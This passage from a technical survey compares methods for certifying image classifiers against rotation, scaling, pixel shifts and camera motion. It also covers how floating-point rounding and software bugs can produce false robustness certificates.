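On MNIST, both deterministic and probabilistic certificates now cover nearly every image for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the best deterministic methods certify about two thirds of the images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and TSS certifies almost as many for 30 degrees. On TinyImageNet, deterministic certificates cover fewer than one image in five, even for rotations of 5 degrees. All the certificates in the table for full-sized ImageNet photographs are probabilistic.

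### TSS against the earlier methods

Li and colleagues compared TSS directly with earlier methods. Its lead was widest for large transformations on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, TSS certified 63.6% of the images, DistSPT 22%, DeepG 10.6% and interval bounds none. For scaling of up to 30%, TSS certified 58.8%, while DeepG and interval bounds certified none. On MNIST, TSS certified 97.2% for the same scaling and DeepG 85.0%.

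These results reflect differences between the networks as well as the certification methods. Li and colleagues trained their own networks for TSS but ran DeepG on its developers' published networks. The developers had trained each network for the transformation they planned to certify, which for CIFAR-10 rotations meant angles of up to 10 degrees. If Li and colleagues used that network for the 30-degree test, they tested it on angles up to three times as large as those it was trained for, and DeepG may have failed to certify some images because the network really did misclassify them when rotated. The comparison doesn't show how many, because it includes attacks on the TSS networks and on undefended networks but not on DeepG's.

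The comparison lists DeepG at 62.5% for 10 degrees. This can't be a count from the 500 test images, because each image is 0.2% of the total and 62.5% is not a multiple of 0.2%. It equals the published 87.8% multiplied by the clean accuracy, so it probably comes from the original paper rather than a new run.

Time also limited DeepG, which had about 1,000 seconds per image. Super-DeepG computes equivalent bounds far faster, certifying 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10 in 1.9 seconds, so pieces of the same width would cover 30 degrees in about 6 seconds. Cohen and colleagues did not test 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap there would remain.

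### Whole-pixel and continuous shifts

TSS certifies shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet, or 45% of the image width. The deterministic methods in the table certify shifts of 1 or 2 pixels on MNIST, at most 7% of the width. However, TSS covers only whole-pixel shifts, which move brightness values without changing them, except at the edges. There are 31,417 such shifts within 100 pixels. The deterministic methods also cover the infinitely many fractional shifts within their range, so DeepG's 2-pixel certificate covers a half-pixel shift, while a 100-pixel TSS certificate does not.

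Li and colleagues also tried enumeration, testing every whole-pixel shift on the networks they had trained for TSS:

| Whole-pixel shifts up to | Number of shifted images | Enumeration | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels (MNIST) | 197 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) | 1,257 | 65.0% | 80.8% |
| 100 pixels (ImageNet) | 31,417 | 43.2% | 50.0% |

The difference on ImageNet is 34 photographs out of 500. TSS does better because its majority vote tolerates a few errors by the base classifier. But its lead is less certain than it looks, because successive shifts with reflection padding don't add exactly at the edges of the image.

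A network can also be unaffected by circular shifts by design, which removes the need for a verifier. In a circular shift, pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so if it also wraps around at the edges, shifting its input by whole pixels shifts its output by the same amount. Averaging over all positions at the end of the network then gives the same class scores. Many networks break this property by keeping only every second position between layers. For example, keeping the first and third positions of the row 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 0, but after the row shifts right by one pixel, the same positions give 0, 1. Always keeping whichever half of the positions has the larger total avoids this. Apart from rounding errors, certified accuracy then equals clean accuracy for every circular whole-pixel shift. The guarantee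 does not cover fractional shifts or real camera movements, which bring new scenery into the frame.

### Computing time

For deterministic methods, the time depends on the number of sub-intervals and the time for each. The CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees either way span 20 degrees, and Cohen and colleagues' measurements show how differently the tools divide them:

| Tool and network | Width of each piece | Pieces | Time per piece |
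|---|---|---|---|
| FGV, CGT network | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 0.00001 s |
| Super-DeepG, CGT network | 0.0125° | 1,600 | 0.0006 s |
| Super-DeepG, DeepG's network | 1° | 20 | 0.1 s |
| DeepG, DeepG's network | 1° | 20 | 120 s |

The first three combinations take one or two seconds per image in total, despite the very different numbers of pieces. The times are this similar for a single parameter. With two parameters, cutting each range into 100,000 parts would produce ten billion pieces, while cutting each into 20 would produce 400.

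TSS takes much longer on large photographs. Certifying rotations took 39 minutes per ImageNet photograph on a computer with one graphics processor, or almost 14 days for the 500 test images. Scaling took 20 minutes per photograph and whole-pixel shifts less than 3 minutes. Allowing brightness changes and small pixel errors along with the rotation raised the time to 58 minutes.

Certification happens once for each test image, but smoothing also slows down every prediction. With 1,000 random copies, BaseSPT took 5 to 7 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

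A smoothing certificate guarantees only that the correct class keeps a majority on the transformed image, and a narrower majority takes more copies to detect reliably. With two classes, if the correct class has a 51% share, a vote needs about 24,000 copies to return the right answer with 99.9% probability. If the share is 60%, it needs about 230. A program that uses fewer copies to save time may therefore sometimes return the wrong class for an image with a valid certificate.

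### Accuracy with and without a certificate

Li and colleagues tested what TSS gains in practice by attacking their smoothed classifiers and undefended networks of the same design, trained only for accuracy on clean images. They used two adaptive attacks, each with 100 starting points per image. The first draws random parameters but favours the ends of the range. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, about 29% of its angles are beyond 27 degrees in either direction, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. The second starts from such points and takes ten steps, each time trying to move every parameter up or down by a tenth of its range and keeping the change that increases the network's error most. The second attack does not apply to whole-pixel shifts.

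In the table, "attacked" means accuracy under the more successful of the two attacks.

| Transformation, up to | TSS: clean | TSS: attacked | TSS: certified | Undefended: clean | Undefended: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Rotation 30° | 82.6% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 88.6% | 21.4% |
| Scaling 30% | 79.8% | 67.0% | 58.8% | 88.6% | 51.2% |
| Shift 20 pixels | 87.0% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 88.6% | 4.2% |
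| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Rotation 30° | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 74.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling 30% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 74.4% | 49.8% |
| Shift 100 pixels | 72.6% | 69.2% | 50.0% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| Rotation 30°, brightness 20% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.8% | 74.4% | 21.2% |

On CIFAR-10, TSS loses 2 to 9 percentage points of clean accuracy but is far more accurate under attack. For ImageNet shifts, it loses only 2 points of clean accuracy and gains 23 points under attack.

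Under rotation attacks on ImageNet, TSS classified 189 of the 500 photographs correctly and the undefended network classified 185, a difference well within the margin of error. On clean photographs, TSS is 28 percentage points less accurate. TSS provides certificates for 152 photographs, while the undefended network has none, so a finer search might find more of its failures. For scaling, TSS is less accurate than the undefended network both on clean photographs and under attack.

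Li and colleagues explain that rotation or scaling alone is too weak an attack even against an undefended network, and that certification lowers clean accuracy. When the attacker can also change the brightness, the undefended network's accuracy falls to 21.2%, and TSS is clearly more accurate.

The undefended networks are also a weak baseline. The TSS networks were trained on randomly transformed images and the undefended ones were not, so part of TSS's advantage under attack may come from this training rather than from smoothing. A network with the same training but no smoothing would be a fairer comparison, although it would still have no certificate.

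## What a certificate covers when the system is used

A certificate can cover a wrong answer as well as a right one. Labels reveal these mistakes in test images, but a user can't check a new image this way because it has no label. Suppose a method certifies 75 of 100 test images and the classifier labels 70 of those 75 correctly. The certified accuracy is 70%, which doesn't show that five other images were certified with wrong answers. If an image was already rotated when the system received it, most of these certificates also don't cover the original, unrotated image.

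A second gap is that nearly all the methods so far transform a flat picture on a computer, whereas a camera that turns or moves takes a new photograph.

### How a moving camera changes the picture

When a camera turns, it records scenery that was outside the frame. Durand and colleagues, who certify networks against camera movements in front of a flat surface, tested how much it matters what fills this new strip. For sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of the images when they filled the strip with black, and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels or reflected the picture. In a real photo, the strip shows whatever is there. The circular mask that TSS uses for rotations can't solve this problem, because a sideways turn brings new scenery inside the circle.

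The light in an image can also change as reflections move and the camera adjusts its exposure. A certificate that allows for uniform brightness changes covers only some of these effects.

If the camera changes position, near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. This effect is called parallax. For a camera that moves sideways by t, a point at horizontal position X and depth Z appears in column

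u = f · (X − t)/Z + c

where f is the focal length in pixels and c the centre of the image. With f = 100 and a movement of 5 cm, a point 1 metre away shifts by 5 pixels and a point 5 metres away by 1 pixel. The movement also uncovers surfaces that nearer objects were hiding, and no calculation on the original picture can supply their colours.

A camera that rotates without changing position produces no parallax, so Durand and colleagues' formulas for rotation hold for a scene of any shape. For changes of position, they assume the camera views a flat surface with nothing in front of it.

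### Smoothing over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, handle parallax by starting from a model of the scene. The model is a dense point cloud, a list of coloured points in space that covers every visible surface. For a camera with rotation R and position t, a point P lands at

(u, v, 1) = K · R⁻¹ · (P − t) / D

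where K is a matrix that holds the focal length and image centre, and D is the depth of the point as seen from the new position. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that lands in it.

The program renders every view directly from the points, so moving the camera by 3 cm and then by 4 cm gives the same picture as moving it by 7 cm. The smoothing proof relies on this property, which a second interpolation would violate. The smoothed classifier votes over views from random camera positions, and the usual radius formula gives a distance in metres or an angle in degrees.

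Hu and colleagues tested this on MetaRoom, a set of simulated pictures of 20 household objects, each on a table in an empty room 3 metres square. They used 120 test views from 2.8 metres away, with 1,000 random camera positions for each and a confidence of 99%. These are the results for a ResNet-50, trained separately for each kind of movement:

| Camera movement, either way | Clean accuracy | Correct at all 100 positions tried | Certified |
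|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, 10 cm | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, 5 cm | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, 5 cm | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll, 7° | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Turn up or down, 2.5° | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Turn sideways, 2.5° | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

The certified shares are high, but the movements are small. At 2.8 metres, moving 10 cm closer enlarges the object by about 4%. The test views also show the same 20 objects as the training views, from other angles.

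The method is demanding to use because the classifier needs views from random positions around the camera's position, which requires either a point cloud of the surroundings or a camera that physically moves. Hu and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with a camera in its hand, using 10 views per prediction, six objects and 114 test poses. They did not compute certificates for the robot. For movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, smoothing raised accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, or four poses.

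### Moving the noise to the pixels

A year later, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for extra views at prediction time in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of the single image it receives, as TSS does for rotations. The method needs a model of the scene only to compute the certificate.

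To compute it, they render the scene from evenly spaced camera positions along one axis and find the certified radius for pixel noise around each view. They then have to show that these radii cover all the views in between. TSS uses a Lipschitz constant for this step, but there isn't one here, because each pixel copies the colour of a single point and its value jumps as the camera moves. If the positions are close enough together, no pixel jumps more than once between two neighbours. Any view in between then matches one neighbour in some pixels and the other neighbour in the rest.

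Let D be the distance between the two neighbouring views. The squared distances from the view in between to its two neighbours add up to at most D², so the smaller distance is at most D/√2. The certificate holds if, for every pair of neighbours,

D/√2 < (σ/2) · minᵢ ( Φ⁻¹(p_A,ᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,ᵢ) )

With D = 1, σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A, the base classifier must correctly label just over 92% of the noisy copies of each view.

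The spacing depends on the point that appears most briefly in any pixel, and finding that point requires the whole point cloud. A second version uses a smaller spacing, computed from how fast points can move across the picture, which is still safe but requires more views. A third version needs only the points visible from one position, which a depth camera can supply. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that the hidden points, which nobody has measured, project close to the visible ones.

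Hu and colleagues report 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the rendered views that the 2022 method uses. The abstract gives the 80% as a share of images, but the list of contributions gives it relative to the 2022 method's result.

Both methods give probabilistic certificates. A 2023 workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, presents what it describes as the first deterministic framework for camera motion, also based on a dense point cloud. The ranges in this line of work can be tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a MetaRoom benchmark with 32 × 56 pixel images and movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which are 10,000 times smaller than the 10 cm and 2.5 degrees in the table. Covering 10 cm either way in pieces of that size would take 10,000 verifier runs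 per image.

### A network that steers a car

Some networks return a number instead of a class. Yang and colleagues applied their training method CGT and their verifier FGV to a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. In this case, the certificate limits how far the predicted steering angle can move when the photograph rotates. FGV bounds the output on every sub-interval of the rotation range and takes the smallest interval that contains all these bounds.

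Yang and colleagues used recorded driving scenes of 66 × 200 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. They compared CGT with ordinary training on rotated images, with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

| Training | Average error | Average error at the worse end of the bounds | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
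| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For the ordinary networks, the bounds allow almost any steering angle from hard left to hard right. FGV's interval bounds are loose on networks trained without CGT, so this doesn't show that those networks are unstable. For the CGT network, the proved range is only 5.43 degrees wide on average, and certification takes 0.11 seconds per image. The CGT network is more accurate than the one with ordinary training but less accurate than the one with dropout.

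These figures are averages, so the bounds on a particular scene may be much wider. The certificate also covers each photograph separately. In a moving car, the steering angle determines what the camera records next, and a series of small errors in the same direction could take the car out of its lane even if every output stays within its bounds.

The rotation in this experiment corresponds to tilting the camera to one side, which doesn't change the correct steering angle. If the car itself turns, the correct angle changes, so proving that the output stays the same would be the wrong goal.

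### Runways

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed Super-DeepG to verify networks that detect the runway as an aircraft lands. Their published experiments use only standard classification datasets, and they name object detection as the next step.

That step changes what the verifier must prove. A detector returns a box around the runway, and when the picture rotates or shifts, the correct box moves with it. A common test divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways passes if the shift is at most a third of its width. A certificate would have to prove that the predicted box passes for every parameter in the range, as both boxes move.

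Durand and colleagues tested a simpler network that reports only whether the runway is visible in an image, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the approach. They chose this low-criticality task to follow 2024 guidance from the US and European aviation regulators. The network was not trained for robustness, and they certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 cm in 1.4 milliseconds.

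Durand and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of limited robustness, although loose bounds may account for some of the missing certificates. Either way, 1% is too low to support a safety case for this network.

### How rounding can make a smoothing certificate false

The proofs behind all these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can completely invalidate smoothing certificates.

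Smoothing works because noisy copies of two similar images look alike, so a classifier can't tell which image a copy came from. When a computer rounds its results, the last digits can show which image it was. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, and a pixel has brightness a = 0.824. Adding noise of −0.768 gives 0.056, and subtracting a and adding it back returns 0.056. If the pixel starts at 0 instead, adding noise of 0.0567 gives 0.0567. Subtracting a now gives −0.7673, which the computer rounds to −0.767, and adding a back gives 0.057 instead of 0.0567. This mismatch shows that the value did not come from a.

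Voráček and Hein used this test as a base classifier, with a = 210/255, noise of 0.5 and standard 64-bit numbers. All 100,000 noisy copies of a passed, so the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

The trick extends to whole images. A classifier constructed this way for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, even though every image has another within a distance of 1 that changes the answer. A dishonest developer who knew the test images could use this construction to fake a certificate.

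For ordinary networks, they found no substantial error. Their repair rounds the noisy image to whole brightness levels before the network sees it, and draws the rounded noise directly from random integers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. It added almost no time, if the program reuses the same noise for every image.

Voráček and Hein demonstrated this only for pixel noise. But TSS relies on the same noise and theorem for rotation and scaling, as do the inner layer of DistSPT and the 2023 camera method, so they share the weakness. The repair is harder to transfer because it assumes that the image starts with whole-number brightness levels, while interpolation produces values in between.

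Rounding a rotated image back to 256 levels changes each value by up to 1/510. The ℓ2 norm of the total change can reach 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.76 for an ImageNet image. The ImageNet figure is half the largest radius that TSS can certify on that dataset at its most successful noise level. TSS can account for this error by adding it to the bound M, but it would then certify fewer images.

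Smoothing over whole-pixel shifts should be less vulnerable because it copies brightness values exactly, leaving no trace in their last digits. The same applies to the 2022 camera method.

Deterministic verifiers can avoid the problem by rounding every bound outwards, as DeepPoly does. Voráček and Hein cite earlier work that produced false certificates from verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, the technique that PWL uses. A geometric certificate also needs outward rounding when the pixel bounds are calculated, before the verifier starts.

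### Errors in the certification program

A correct theorem doesn't protect a user from a mistake in the code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published for pixel noise. It computes a limit L on how fast the difference between two class scores can change with the image. It then certifies a radius ε if the winning score leads every other score by more than ε · L. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make it issue false certificates:

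- To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds a tiny number to a length. If a layer has very small weights, this makes L far too low.
- If all the class scores are equal, the program certifies the answer at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an image that produces such a tie.
- With extremely small weights, rounding turns L into zero, and the program certifies everything.

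To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the true value of L almost unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of those images, they found changes within that radius that fooled the network.

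The algorithm's design was also flawed, because it approached L from below and so gave too small a value if stopped early. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with one that approaches L from above, and wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The new program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

The program certified 95.74% of the images at a radius of 0.3 on an MNIST network trained for this kind of certificate, compared with 95.76% for the old program. Computing the limits took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, after which each image took about 8 milliseconds. The proof assumes that the network calculates exactly, but the real network rounds, so the proof doesn't fully cover it. The program also handles only simple ReLU networks without convolutional layers. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy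 of 57.7%.

The verified program could supply one part of a geometric certificate, the limit on how fast the scores change with the image. The code that bounds how fast the image changes with the angle or shift needs equal care, and Durand and colleagues found the errors in PWL in that code. They checked their corrected constants against slopes measured at many points along the brightness curves. This check can expose a mistake but can't prove that none is left.
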